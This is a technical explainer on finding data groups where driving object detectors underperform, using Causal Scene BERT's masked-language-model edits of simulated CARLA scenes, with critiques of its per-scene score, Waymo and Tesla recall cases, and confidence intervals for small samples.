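# Finding the data groups on which driving perception fails, by editing simulated scenes

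## What is an underperforming data group, and how are such groups usually found?

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of what surrounds the vehicle, such as a lorry ahead or a cyclist on the right. Planning uses that description to decide where the car goes and how fast. Much of perception uses object detectors, models that draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box a class ("car", "bicycle") and a confidence. Engineers train a detector on images in which people have marked the correct boxes, and usually judge it by its average score on other images of the same kind.

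A detector with a good average score can still do very poorly on one kind of scene. It may find nearly every car but miss most bicycles, or work well except on wet roads. A data group (also called a slice, subgroup or subpopulation) is a set of scenes or objects that share a property someone can describe, such as bicycles or wet roads. An underperforming group is one on which the detector does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. Developers have mostly learned of such groups after something went wrong. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Scene BERT*, proposed looking for them beforehand by changing one thing in a simulated street scene and measuring the effect on the detector's score.

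### Boxes, confidence and scores

The model gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and boxes that score below a chosen cut-off are discarded. With a higher cut-off, the detector reports fewer objects that are not there but misses more real ones.

A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and it ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. If the error grows to 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. A common rule accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, so it would accept only the first prediction.

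Given such a rule, recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Average precision (AP) combines the two over a whole dataset. The AP for bicycles is computed by sorting all the "bicycle" boxes from most to least confident, recording the precision up to and including each correct box, and averaging those figures over all the real bicycles, with zero for any that the detector never found. If there are three real bicycles and four boxes, and only the third box is wrong, the precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, so the AP is about 0.92. Without the last box, the AP would be 0.67. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation, and many average the AP over classes to get mean average precision (mAP).

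AP measures performance across a dataset rather than on a single image, so Resnick and colleagues had to devise a separate score for individual scenes before they could look for difficult ones.

### How a weak group disappears in an average

Here is an invented test set of 10,000 objects, with recall as the score.

| | Objects | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9,900 | 9,702 | 98% |
| Bicycles | 100 | 40 | 40% |
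| All | 10,000 | 9,742 | 97.4% |

The detector misses three in five bicycles, yet its overall recall is 97.4%. Overall recall would be 97.0% if it found no bicycles and 98.0% if it found them as reliably as cars, a difference of only one percentage point. A new version that found 50 more cars but missed all 40 bicycles that the current one finds would have higher overall recall, so an engineer who chose between versions by that measure would ship it.

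Scoring each class separately would expose this problem, and mAP partly does this, but it works only because "bicycle" is a class in the labels. Training a detector doesn't require labels such as "wet road" or "car facing the camera", and a weakness tied to one of those properties will be spread across all the classes. There are very many properties one could check, and even more when they are combined (bicycles at dusk, bicycles at dusk half behind a van).

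A low score on a small group can also be due to chance. Suppose the detector finds nine of the ten tractors in a test set. Its recall on tractors is then 90%, eight points below its recall on cars. But a detector that found every kind of object 98% of the time would miss at least one of the ten tractors about 18% of the time. The word "clearly" in the definition of an underperforming group rules out cases like this. Chance could not plausibly explain the 40% on a hundred bicycles.

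The same arithmetic applies in training. Standard training lowers the average error over the training set, so if one object in a hundred is a bicycle, bicycles have little effect on the result. Resnick and colleagues attribute the high error on atypical groups to this kind of imbalance. Some training methods give weak groups more weight, but Resnick and colleagues note that most of them require knowing the groups in advance.

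### The usual loop

Resnick and colleagues describe how developers of automated vehicles usually find underperforming data groups. The process starts when a human driver takes over from the software, there is a crash, or a model does badly on a stretch of recorded or simulated driving. A team then reviews the flagged material and sorts it by suspected cause, such as trucks or low sun. The developers collect more data of each kind, pay people to label it, and retrain the model with the added data.

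Collecting data by group at this stage saves labelling. In the invented test set above, one object in a hundred is a bicycle. A team would have to label about 100,000 objects to get 1,000 more labelled bicycles from ordinary data, meaning further scenes drawn from the same distribution as the training set (papers call this IID data).

The loop improves models, but only after they have failed, sometimes on a public road. It misses conditions that have not yet caused a noticed failure. The sorting is also slow and expensive because experts have to look at the scenes.

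A deeper difficulty is that the suspected cause may be wrong. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a scene in which the detector missed a truck. The cause could be the truck itself, the arrangement of the things around it, the weather, or light reflecting off a puddle into the camera, and any of these may matter only in combination with another. Five candidate factors give 31 possible combinations, and the failed image is equally consistent with all of them. If the team guesses "trucks" and the cause was the puddle, it will spend its labelling budget on trucks. The retrained model may even pass on the original image, because it has seen that image or a similar one, while the weakness remains. Resnick and colleagues argue that a team that doesn't know the cause can't be sure the problem is fixed, because it doesn't know which other scenes to test.

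### Conditions that driving on the road exposed

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, went through a version of this loop in 2026. Most of this account is Waymo's own, from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator to which US manufacturers report safety defects. Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. An internal safety committee began meeting about these events on 20 April. The safety engineer Philip Koopman remarks in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the 11 April event led to no apparent immediate action. The criticism is fair, but it benefits from hindsight, because a single failure does not show which group it belongs to.

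Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. Then on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction. In its recall report, Waymo describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and Waymo does not say how much each contributed. This vagueness may be partly legal caution, but Waymo's public diagnosis went no further even though it owned the cars and had their data. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo addressed both faults by installing software on its driverless cars that improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one.

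The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the state's motor vehicle department cited recurring entries into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and as of 30 November it was keeping them off freeways while it worked on a fix. These reports don't show whether the June software failed to fix the original fault or the autumn incidents had a different cause. "Construction zones" is a broad group that includes both a missed sign at a ramp and a gap between cones encountered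 at speed, and a repair for one may not help with the other.

A Waymo car failed in a different way on a flooded road. On 20 April 2026 the car, which was empty, met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo left the field for the cause blank, but this behaviour points to planning, because the car had registered the hazard and did not stop. Perception may also have played a part, since a better estimate of the depth might have made the decision easier. But training a detector on more pictures of floods would be an odd first response, because the car had already detected the water. As an interim measure, Waymo kept its cars away from roads and weather where such floods were likely, and NHTSA wrote back asking Waymo to describe a final remedy.

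A better example of a failure in perception itself is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage and moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis. By then the count was nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's main concern is that FSD did not detect its own impairment, or warned the driver too late. In further crashes revealed in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

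The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla began developing an update to the part of FSD that detects impaired visibility on 28 June 2024, seven months later. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Failures have to be found before they can be sorted into groups, and Tesla had trouble finding them, with more than two million cars on the road. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks that crashes may have gone uncounted as a result.

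In July 2026, NHTSA followed up in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) by asking Tesla for the maximum distance at which its system detects an object and the maximum at which it can classify one, with separate figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA was therefore requesting scores by data group instead of an average. Neither company's filings contain such scores, so we can only infer, though reasonably, that low visibility or construction zones are underperforming groups in the strict sense.

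### Simulator, scene graph and intervention

Each event in these records happened once, so nobody can repeat the 19 April drive up to the Phoenix ramp with a brighter sign and everything else unchanged. Engineers can replay the recording to a new version of the software to see how it handles the same input, but the recording contains only the scene that occurred.

A driving simulator removes this limit. It is a program that holds a three-dimensional model of streets, vehicles, people and weather, moves the traffic, and renders the view from a camera on a chosen car. Resnick and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator common in automated driving research. They needed one that could start from a scene they specified, drive the other vehicles sensibly, and return a full description of the scene on request. A simulator can also generate many scenes in parallel, and it supplies the correct boxes with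 each image, because its data include every object's position. However, the images are artificial, and a detector may behave differently on them than on photographs. This difference, called the simulation-to-reality gap, limits what any simulated test can prove about a real car.

A scene graph describes the scene as a structured list of its contents. In Resnick and colleagues' version, the graph has an entry for each vehicle and pedestrian, for the weather, for the camera and for the car that carries it. Links between entries record what belongs to what, so a road is the parent of the vehicles on it. Each entry has attributes, such as a vehicle's type, position and rotation, or the weather's cloudiness, rain, puddles, wind and sun angle. The graph completely determines the image, so any difference between two images must come from a difference between their graphs.

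An intervention is a deliberate change to one element of the scene that keeps the other scene settings the same. The term comes from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. In the example of the missed truck, suppose the scene began with a car in the truck's place, and the detector found the car. An engineer replaces the car with the truck and renders the scene again, and the detector misses the truck. The weather, the puddle and the surrounding traffic are the same in both graphs, so none of them alone can explain the difference. That still leaves several possible causes, since a truck is taller than a car, hides more of the street behind it and casts a larger shadow. The puddle may also contribute in combination with the truck. Making the same replacement on many other streets, most of them without a puddle, would help to show whether it does.

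## How does editing a simulated scene expose a failing group?

Causal Scene BERT automates this kind of replacement, repeats it on thousands of scenes, and compares the detector's scores before and after each edit. It then gathers all edits of one kind, such as those that turned a vehicle into a particular model of bicycle, and counts how often they greatly lowered the score. A kind of edit that often does so points to a data group on which the detector may be weak.

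Resnick, Litany and colleagues presented an early version at a workshop in *Causal BERT* (2021). The longer 2022 paper tested Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector design. One part of the network proposes regions of the image that may hold an object, and another decides what each region contains and adjusts its bounding box.

### Making the scenes

Resnick and colleagues used the same procedure to generate each scene in CARLA. Their program picked one of two ready-made towns, either Town03, which has a five-lane junction, a roundabout and a tunnel, or Town05, a grid of multi-lane streets with a bridge. It chose a preset weather pattern at random. To keep the viewpoint and traffic density realistic, it drew the camera's calibration and the number of vehicles from the statistics of nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore. It then placed the vehicles, twenty pedestrians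 and the test car carrying the camera at random points suited to each, and switched on the autopilot.

CARLA does not place an object where it would collide with something, including the ground. When a placement failed, the program tried again from slightly higher up, so some vehicles started in the air and dropped onto the road. The simulation ran for 50 time steps to let them land and join the traffic. It then ran for another 150 steps, and the program saved every fifteenth step as a frame, for ten frames per run. Each frame consisted of a scene graph, an image and the true boxes. The method treats a frame as a still picture, so nothing moves or reacts after an edit.

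CARLA's suggested way of computing the true boxes often went wrong when one object hid another. Resnick and colleagues therefore kept a box only if it was at least 30 pixels high and its object was within 250 metres. They also required at least a fifth of the object to be unobstructed and set a minimum size of 1,300 pixels. They describe these rules as better than what they replaced but "not airtight".

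The images came from an older version of CARLA, which now runs on a much newer graphics engine, Unreal Engine 5.8. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, MattRoweEAIF (2025) announced a tool that restyles the simulator's output from a text prompt, changing the buildings, vehicles, weather or light. The tool can change much of the picture at once, so an engineer using it for this kind of test would have to restyle the original and edited images in the same way.

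### Turning a scene into a sequence

The method chooses its edits with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden items of a sequence. Such models work on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, like words. A scene graph is a branching structure full of continuous numbers, so Resnick and colleagues flattened it into a list and converted every number into tokens.

| Part of the scene | Tokens | What they encode |
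|---|---|---|
| Weather | 10 | Cloudiness, rain, puddles, wind, sun angle and so on |
| Camera | 5 | Calibration |
| Test car | 15 | Position (three coordinates) and rotation (two angles), at three tokens each |
| Each other vehicle or pedestrian | 17 | The same 15, plus two for its type |

A scene with ten other vehicles and the usual twenty pedestrians becomes a sequence of 30 + (17 × 30) = 540 tokens.

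After the program subtracts the lowest possible value, each coordinate runs from 0 to just under 600. Three tokens give the hundreds, the remaining whole units and the first decimal, so 347.2 becomes 3, 47, 2. (The formula in the paper multiplies the middle token by ten, which must be a mistake, because that token runs up to 99.) This split needs a vocabulary of only 116 values, whereas a separate token for every possible coordinate would need 6,000, most of them rare in the training data. The program splits angles, which run from 0 to 360 degrees, in the same way. Rounding loses a little precision when CARLA rebuilds a scene from its tokens, but Resnick and colleagues found the effect marginal.

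The ten weather settings are also continuous in CARLA, but the training scenes used only 15 preset combinations of them, so each weather token takes a few values. If a detector fails at a cloud level that none of the presets includes, no edit will reveal it. CARLA now has 14 weather settings, including fog density and dust storms, so an encoding made today could cover more of the conditions in which Tesla's system had trouble.

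### Choosing a plausible edit

The method is named after BERT, the best-known masked language model, which Devlin and colleagues published in 2019. Such a model is trained to predict a few hidden tokens in a sequence from all the others. When trained on scene sequences, it learns regularities of the traffic. For example, given a car's position but not its heading, it should assign high probability to headings that follow the lane.

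To make an edit, the program hides either the weather or one vehicle's type, rotation or location. The model gives a probability for each possible replacement, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A car might become another car, a lorry or a bicycle. CARLA then renders the edited scene. A heading takes up three tokens and a vehicle type two, so one edit can require refilling several tokens, and the paper does not explain how the program coordinated them. This matters for weather because the training data has only 15 weather patterns. If only one of the ten weather settings were hidden, the model could usually infer it from the other nine and would put back the old value.

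The edits never add or delete an object, so they cannot show directly whether crowding, or the presence of a particular object, makes a detector do worse. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from real nuScenes photographs. An image generator deletes one detected object at a time and fills in the background, so each photograph yields one edited version per detected object.

The masked language model never receives the detector's output, so it doesn't aim its edits at failures, and the program finds them only by trying many edits. Adversarial methods, which search for inputs that make a model fail, usually find a failure sooner. But Resnick and colleagues object that a hard scene found this way may be unlike real traffic, and that finding it doesn't reveal what made it hard. Choosing edits without the detector's output has another advantage for finding groups. If a fifth of the edits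 to a bicycle worsen detection, that fraction estimates how often such a change would do so in ordinary simulated traffic, whereas a fraction from an adversarial search would partly depend on how intensively the search targeted failures.

Choosing edits uniformly at random, without a model, would often produce unrealistic scenes. If cars on a two-way street point within 10 degrees of the lane, in either direction of travel, then plausible headings cover 40 of the 360 degrees, and a uniform draw leaves the car askew eight times out of nine. A detector may well fail on a car parked across the road, or on a flying truck, an example from Resnick and colleagues. But people would then have to sort the realistic failures from the rest, and a detector of limited size that trained on flying trucks might have less capacity left for things it will actually encounter. Resnick and colleagues tested this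 reasoning by running random edits as a comparison.

Without edits, the scene generator would practically never produce two scenes that differ in only one respect, because a scene contains hundreds of tokens.

"Plausible" here means likely under the scene generator, which is only partly modelled on real roads. The vehicle counts and camera settings come from real data, but the traffic behaviour comes from CARLA's autopilot, the street layouts from its towns, and the weather from a random choice among presets. The masked language model can reproduce this mixture but cannot correct it. It will hardly ever propose an overturned lorry, because lorries in CARLA's ordinary traffic stay upright. This is a weakness of the approach, since some of the rarest scenes are among the most dangerous. Preferring likely edits is therefore much less suitable for finding every hazard than for deciding which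 common failures to repair first.

The masked language model also only approximates the generator, and its errors build up over several edits, so most of the experiments make only one edit.

### Why average precision will not do

Failing to detect one bicycle barely changes an AP computed over thousands of images. AP also ranks the boxes from all the images in one list, so an image's effect on the score depends on the other images. In *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2022) give an example with three pictures of ducks and donkeys. Two detectors get the same mAP, although one of them draws no boxes in two of the pictures. Otani and colleagues also note that a false box in one image may or may not lower mAP, depending on the detections in the others. If Causal Scene BERT used such a score, the measured effect of editing one street scene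 would depend partly on unrelated scenes.

One could compute AP for each image as if it were a whole dataset. Otani and colleagues tried this on 772 photographs for which annotators had chosen the better of two detectors' results. Single-image mAP agreed with the annotators 70% of the time. Otani and colleagues' own measure agreed 81% of the time at its best settings and 58% at another, but they picked the best settings on these same photographs, which somewhat favors their measure in the comparison. Single-image AP is also limited in before-and-after tests because it uses only the order of the confidences. It does not change when a detector's confidence in a correct box collapses, as long as no false box overtakes it.

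### The score for one scene

Resnick and colleagues wanted their score to favour a few well-placed boxes, as AP does, and to cover every object in the image, because editing one vehicle can affect how well the detector finds the objects near it. They compute the score in four steps.

1. Sort the predicted boxes from most to least confident.
2. Taking them in that order, pair each with the unclaimed true box that it overlaps most. If their IoU is above 0.05, the prediction claims that true box.
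3. Multiply each prediction's confidence by its IoU.
4. Average the products over all the predictions.

For *n* predictions with confidences *c*, the score is therefore

*f* = (*c*₁ × IoU₁ + *c*₂ × IoU₂ + … + *c*ₙ × IoUₙ) ÷ *n*

and it lies between 0 and 1. Resnick (2022), in *Identifying, addressing, and understanding challenging cases in Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same method, explains that no later prediction can use a true box once another has claimed it. Two boxes on one car therefore do not both earn credit.

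The limit of 0.05 is far below the usual 0.5, but it only affects how predictions are matched to objects. The credit still depends on the IoU. The low limit can produce a wrong match when a confident stray box overlaps the edge of a bicycle, because the bicycle is then matched to the stray box, leaving nothing for a better-placed, less confident box to match.

The score change δ is the score of the edited scene minus the score of the original, so a harmful edit has a negative δ. The edited scene has its own true bounding boxes, because a bicycle fills a different part of the image from the car it replaced.

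In an invented scene with two cars, the detector finds one with a confidence of 0.98 and an IoU of 0.90, and the other with 0.95 and 0.88. Multiplying each confidence by its IoU gives 0.882 and 0.836, and their mean, the score, is 0.859. An edit then turns the second car into a bicycle. The detector finds the remaining car exactly as before, but its box for the bicycle has a confidence of 0.34 and an IoU of 0.60. It also draws a box with a confidence of 0.95 on empty road, where the IoU is 0. The three products are 0.882, 0.204 and 0, so the score is 0.362 and δ is −0.497. Resnick and colleagues counted an edit as significant if it moved the score by at least 0.2 in either direction, so this edit would count.

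They show a similar real case, in which an edit replaced a police car with a cyclist. The detector found the cyclist with 87% confidence but was more confident that a blank patch on the left of the image was a vehicle. After another edit rotated the cyclist, its confidence in the cyclist fell to 34%, while its confidence in the imaginary vehicle was still 95%.

### Objects that get no box

The last step averages over the detector's predictions, so it leaves out any object for which the detector makes no prediction. Suppose that in the invented scene the detector draws no box on the bicycle and no false boxes. The average then includes only the prediction for the remaining car, and the score rises to 0.882 even though the detector has missed the cyclist.

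| Detector's output | Score | δ | Single-image AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene, both cars found | 0.859 | | 1.00 |
| Bicycle found weakly, plus a false box | 0.362 | −0.497 | 0.83 |
| Bicycle found weakly, no false box | 0.543 | −0.316 | 1.00 |
| Bicycle not found, no false box | 0.882 | +0.023 | 0.50 |

The AP column counts cars and bicycles as one vehicle class and accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. AP has the opposite weakness, since it drops by half when the detector misses the bicycle but does not change when the detector still finds the bicycle with lower confidence.

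Resnick and colleagues write that they "take the mean over all predictions", and the dissertation repeats the sentence. Neither text mentions a penalty for true boxes that no prediction matched, though their code may have included one. They certainly regarded misses as failures, because their main illustration shows a detector that misses a cyclist after one edit and every object after a change of weather. Under the score as described, missing the cyclist would not lower the result unless the other boxes also got worse. Missing every object would leave no predictions to average, so the score would be undefined.

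Zero would be the natural convention there. Resnick and colleagues later found that scenes with very low scores tended to contain few objects, which fits that convention. But a single false box in a nearly empty scene would also produce a low score, so this does not establish what the code did.

Other measures avoid the problem by counting missed objects. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) defines an error that sums the misplacement of each correct box, adds one for each false box and each missed object, and divides the total by the number of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects. If the detector finds the car and misses the bicycle, this error is at least 0.5 however well the car's box fits. Otani and colleagues' measure pairs predictions with true boxes to give the smallest total mismatch and adds a fixed penalty for any object left over. Causal Scene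 BERT would only need to treat every unclaimed true box as one more prediction with a product of zero. The score when the bicycle is missed would then be 0.882 ÷ 2 = 0.441, and δ would be −0.418.

The flaw's effect depends on the confidence cut-off, which the paper does not report. With a low cut-off, a detector often outputs at least a low-confidence box near an object that it mostly misses, and the score falls as it should. But a low cut-off also admits more false boxes, and every false box has a product of zero, whatever its confidence. Two false boxes at 5% confidence would cut the original scene's score from 0.859 to 0.430, although most engineers would ignore them. The bicycles that the search ranked highest also had very low AP, so the flaw did not hide those, but it could have hidden groups of objects for which the detector outputs no box at all.

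Two smaller gaps concern the true boxes. Each true box consists of four numbers with no class attached, so a well-placed box on a bicycle would earn full credit even if the detector called it a car. The minimum size can also remove a true box during an edit. A distant car seen from behind might fill a box of 45 by 36 pixels (1,620 in total), while a cyclist at the same spot fills one of 15 by 41 (615 in total). The cyclist's box is below the minimum, so it is not counted as a true box. A detector is then penalized for a false box if it finds the cyclist, but not if it misses the cyclist. This affects only objects near the size limit, but it affects bicycles more than cars because bicycles are narrow, and it could make bicycles look harder to detect than they are.

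### From single edits to a ranked list

Resnick and colleagues made one edit in each of 10,000 test scenes and scored the results with one of their smallest detectors, trained on 10,000 images from Town03. They grouped the edits by what had changed: a vehicle type, a heading or a weather pattern. They then ranked the groups by the percentage of edits that had a large harmful effect.

An edit can count against a group by adding one of its objects to a scene or by removing one. If replacing a car with a bicycle lowers the score by at least 0.2, the edit counts against the bicycle. So does replacing a bicycle with a car, if that raises the score by at least 0.2. This rule is sound because δ depends only on the two scenes, so reversing an edit reverses the sign of δ. Counting both directions also gives more evidence about rare types. For example, if 18 of the 90 edits that add a certain bicycle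 lower the score by at least 0.2, and 6 of the 30 that remove it raise the score by that much, then 24 of 120 edits, or 20%, count against that bicycle.

Combined with the missing penalty, however, the same rule can identify the wrong vehicle as hard to detect. Suppose the detector finds a bicycle weakly, as in the third row of the table above, and an edit turns it into a motorcycle that the detector misses completely. The score rises from 0.543 to 0.882, so the edit counts as evidence that bicycles, rather than motorcycles, are hard to detect.

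The ranking excluded groups with fewer than 20 edits, which is a low threshold. If the true rate of harm in a group is 10%, a sample of 20 edits will show 15% or more about a third of the time. The problem is worst for headings, because the encoding splits them by degree, so cars turned by 177 and 178 degrees fall into different groups. Resnick and colleagues advise reading a result for one heading as applying to a range of similar headings.

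The threshold of 0.2 is also harder for a single vehicle to reach in a crowded scene. The score is an average, so in a scene with six predictions, one box that goes from perfect to worthless lowers it by at most a sixth, or 0.17. A poorly detected bicycle on a busy street may therefore never reach the threshold unless the edit also produces false boxes or disturbs the boxes around it. Comparisons between vehicle types should still be valid if the types appear in similar traffic. Comparisons between vehicles and weather are less reliable, because a change of weather can lower the score of every box at once, and crowding does not dilute that effect. A given percentage for a weather pattern therefore does not mean the same thing as that percentage for a bicycle.

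Resnick and colleagues left location out of the ranking because the masked language model often moved a vehicle out of the camera's view. That effectively deletes the vehicle, so δ depends on how well the detector had found it and on what was hidden behind it.

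## Which groups did the search find, and were they truly hard for the detector?

The search ranked bicycles as the hardest vehicles, and a separate test confirmed that the detector did very badly on them. The rest of the ranking is less certain, partly because some groups had only 20 or 30 edits.

Resnick and colleagues ranked the groups using 10,000 edits and a small Faster R-CNN trained on images from Town03, and published 13 rows to illustrate the ranking. An edit counts as harmful for a group if adding the group lowers the scene score by at least 0.2 or removing it raises the score by at least 0.2. The harmful counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments.

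| Group | Edits | Harmful | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 123 | 30 | 24.4% | 17.7–32.7% |
| Cloudy Dark | 36 | 7 | 19.4% | 9.8–35.0% |
| Gazelle bicycle | 122 | 23 | 18.9% | 12.9–26.7% |
| Cloudy Dark Puddles | 29 | 5 | 17.2% | 7.6–34.5% |
| Crossbike bicycle | 121 | 20 | 16.5% | 11.0–24.2% |
| Rotation 178 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5.2–36.0% |
| Rotation 121 | 23 | 3 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
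| Kawasaki motorcycle | 92 | 6 | 6.5% | 3.0–13.5% |
| Cybertruck | 94 | 6 | 6.4% | 3.0–13.2% |
| Carla Cola truck | 198 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5–10.3% |
| Sunny Puddles | 56 | 3 | 5.4% | 1.8–14.6% |
| Citroen C3 | 188 | 3 | 1.6% | 0.5–4.6% |
| Mercedes | 206 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.5% |

Resnick's team labelled the first seven groups "likely challenging", the next four "borderline" and the two cars "easy". They describe rotation 178 as a car facing the test car and rotation 121 as a car turned to the left.

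Of all the edits, 10.2% changed the score by at least 0.2 in either direction. Each edit removes one group and adds another, and can count against only one of them. If the ranking covers the same edits, the average group has a harm rate of about 5%. The three bicycles have three to five times that rate, and the Cybertruck and the Cola truck are close to average.

### Testing the groups by average precision

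*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats the groups that an automated search returns as hypotheses that someone must then validate. Resnick and colleagues checked several groups by building a test set for each and computing the detector's AP on it.

To build a test set for a vehicle type, the researchers took existing scenes, picked three to six vehicles in each, and turned them all into that type. For a heading, they rotated the same vehicles, and for weather, they changed only the weather. Because they picked the same vehicles every time, the test sets for different types share the same streets and positions. They then trained the small detector four times, each time on 10,000 images not used in the other runs, and scored each version on every test set.

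All four versions gave similar results. They did best on ordinary scenes from Town03 and slightly worse on those from Town05. They also did well on the Citroen and the Mercedes. Results were reasonable for the Cola truck and Sunny Puddles, mediocre for the Cybertruck, poor for the two headings and terrible for the bicycles, whose AP was below 30 out of 100. Surprisingly, the detectors handled Cloudy Dark well, although the search had ranked it second.

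This strongly confirms that bicycles are hard for the detector. The scene score, as the paper describes it, can leave out an object that gets no box at all, but AP includes every such miss. The use of four training sets also rules out a quirk in one sample of images, though not a peculiarity of the scene generator that produced all of them. AP could still be biased because it uses the same minimum object size as the scene score, and that rule can make bicycles look harder to detect than they are. This seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, but separate AP figures for near and distant objects would show how much it matters.

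The check covers fewer than a dozen groups, so it is better at revealing groups the search wrongly flagged as hard than hard groups it missed. Finding a vehicle type that the search wrongly ranked as easy would require building a test set for it. CARLA has few enough vehicle types that building one for each would be practical.

### Dark, cloudy weather

The Cloudy Dark result is probably not due to chance. Cloudy Dark and its variant with puddles were harmful in 12 of 65 edits combined. If the true rate were 5%, that many harmful edits would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

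A better explanation may be that the scene score and AP respond differently to low confidence. Confidence affects AP only through the order in which it ranks the boxes in a test set. Suppose a detector in daylight draws a box on every car with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9, and darkness lowers the confidence to 0.6 without moving the boxes. The scene score drops from 0.81 to 0.54, so the edit counts as harmful. But if darkness lowers the confidence of false boxes by the same proportion, the order stays the same, and the AP on a test set of dark scenes is as high as before.

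If this happened, the search may have correctly flagged the weather. With a confidence cut-off of 0.7, this invented detector would report every car by day and none in the dark. Weather edits also reach the 0.2 threshold more easily than edits to one vehicle, which may have raised Cloudy Dark in the ranking. Resnick and colleagues do not report the confidences on their Cloudy Dark test set. Computing the scene score on that set, alongside the AP, would help decide between these explanations.

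They conclude that the search agrees well with AP when considering only vehicle types and headings. This describes the results fairly, but they left out weather after seeing that it did not fit. Their discussion of AP covers two weather patterns, one that matched the ranking and one that contradicted it, which is too few to judge how well the search works for weather in general.

### How much can 20 edits show?

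The heading of 178 degrees is in the "likely challenging" tier because three of its 20 edits were harmful. The usual formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed share of harmful edits and *n* is the number of edits. Here the interval runs from −1% to 31%, but a negative rate is impossible.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results with known true rates. They studied language model evaluations, but the same statistics apply to any series of successes and failures. Even with 100 results, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table above uses. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also adopts the Wilson interval, for tests that repeat a task only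 a few times. It notes that the usual interval has zero width when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

For *x* harmful edits out of *n*, the Wilson interval is

(*x* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* ÷ (*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The first part is the share one would get after adding about two harmful and two harmless edits to the count, which pulls extreme results from small samples towards the middle. For 3 of 20, the first part is 4.92 ÷ 23.84 = 0.206 and the second is 0.154, so the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. On this evidence, cars at 178 degrees could be no harder than the average group or harder than any of the bicycles. The case that this heading is difficult therefore rests on the AP test and hardly at all on the search.

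Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the edits were independent. The ten frames from each simulation run share a town, a weather pattern and many of the same vehicles. If the three harmful edits at 178 degrees all came from one run, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Bowyer and colleagues found that simple intervals contain the true value less often than stated when results are clustered like this. Resnick and colleagues do not say how many runs their 10,000 test scenes came from.

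Resnick's team placed the cut-off between hard and easy groups between the Cybertruck (mediocre AP), at 6.4%, and the Cola truck (reasonable AP), at 6.0%. Their intervals, 3% to 13% and 3.5% to 10%, overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are equal, but this difference is less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points either way. One fewer harmful edit would have put the Cybertruck at 5.3%, below the Cola truck. If the true rates were 6.4% and 6.0%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 57,000 edits of each vehicle.

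They also chose the 6% cut-off after seeing the AP results. A cut-off chosen this way will often divide a short list correctly, so its success here is no evidence that 6% would work for another detector or simulator. But the three bicycles were harmful in 73 of 366 edits (20%) and the two ordinary cars in 5 of 394 (1.3%), so any cut-off between those rates would separate them.

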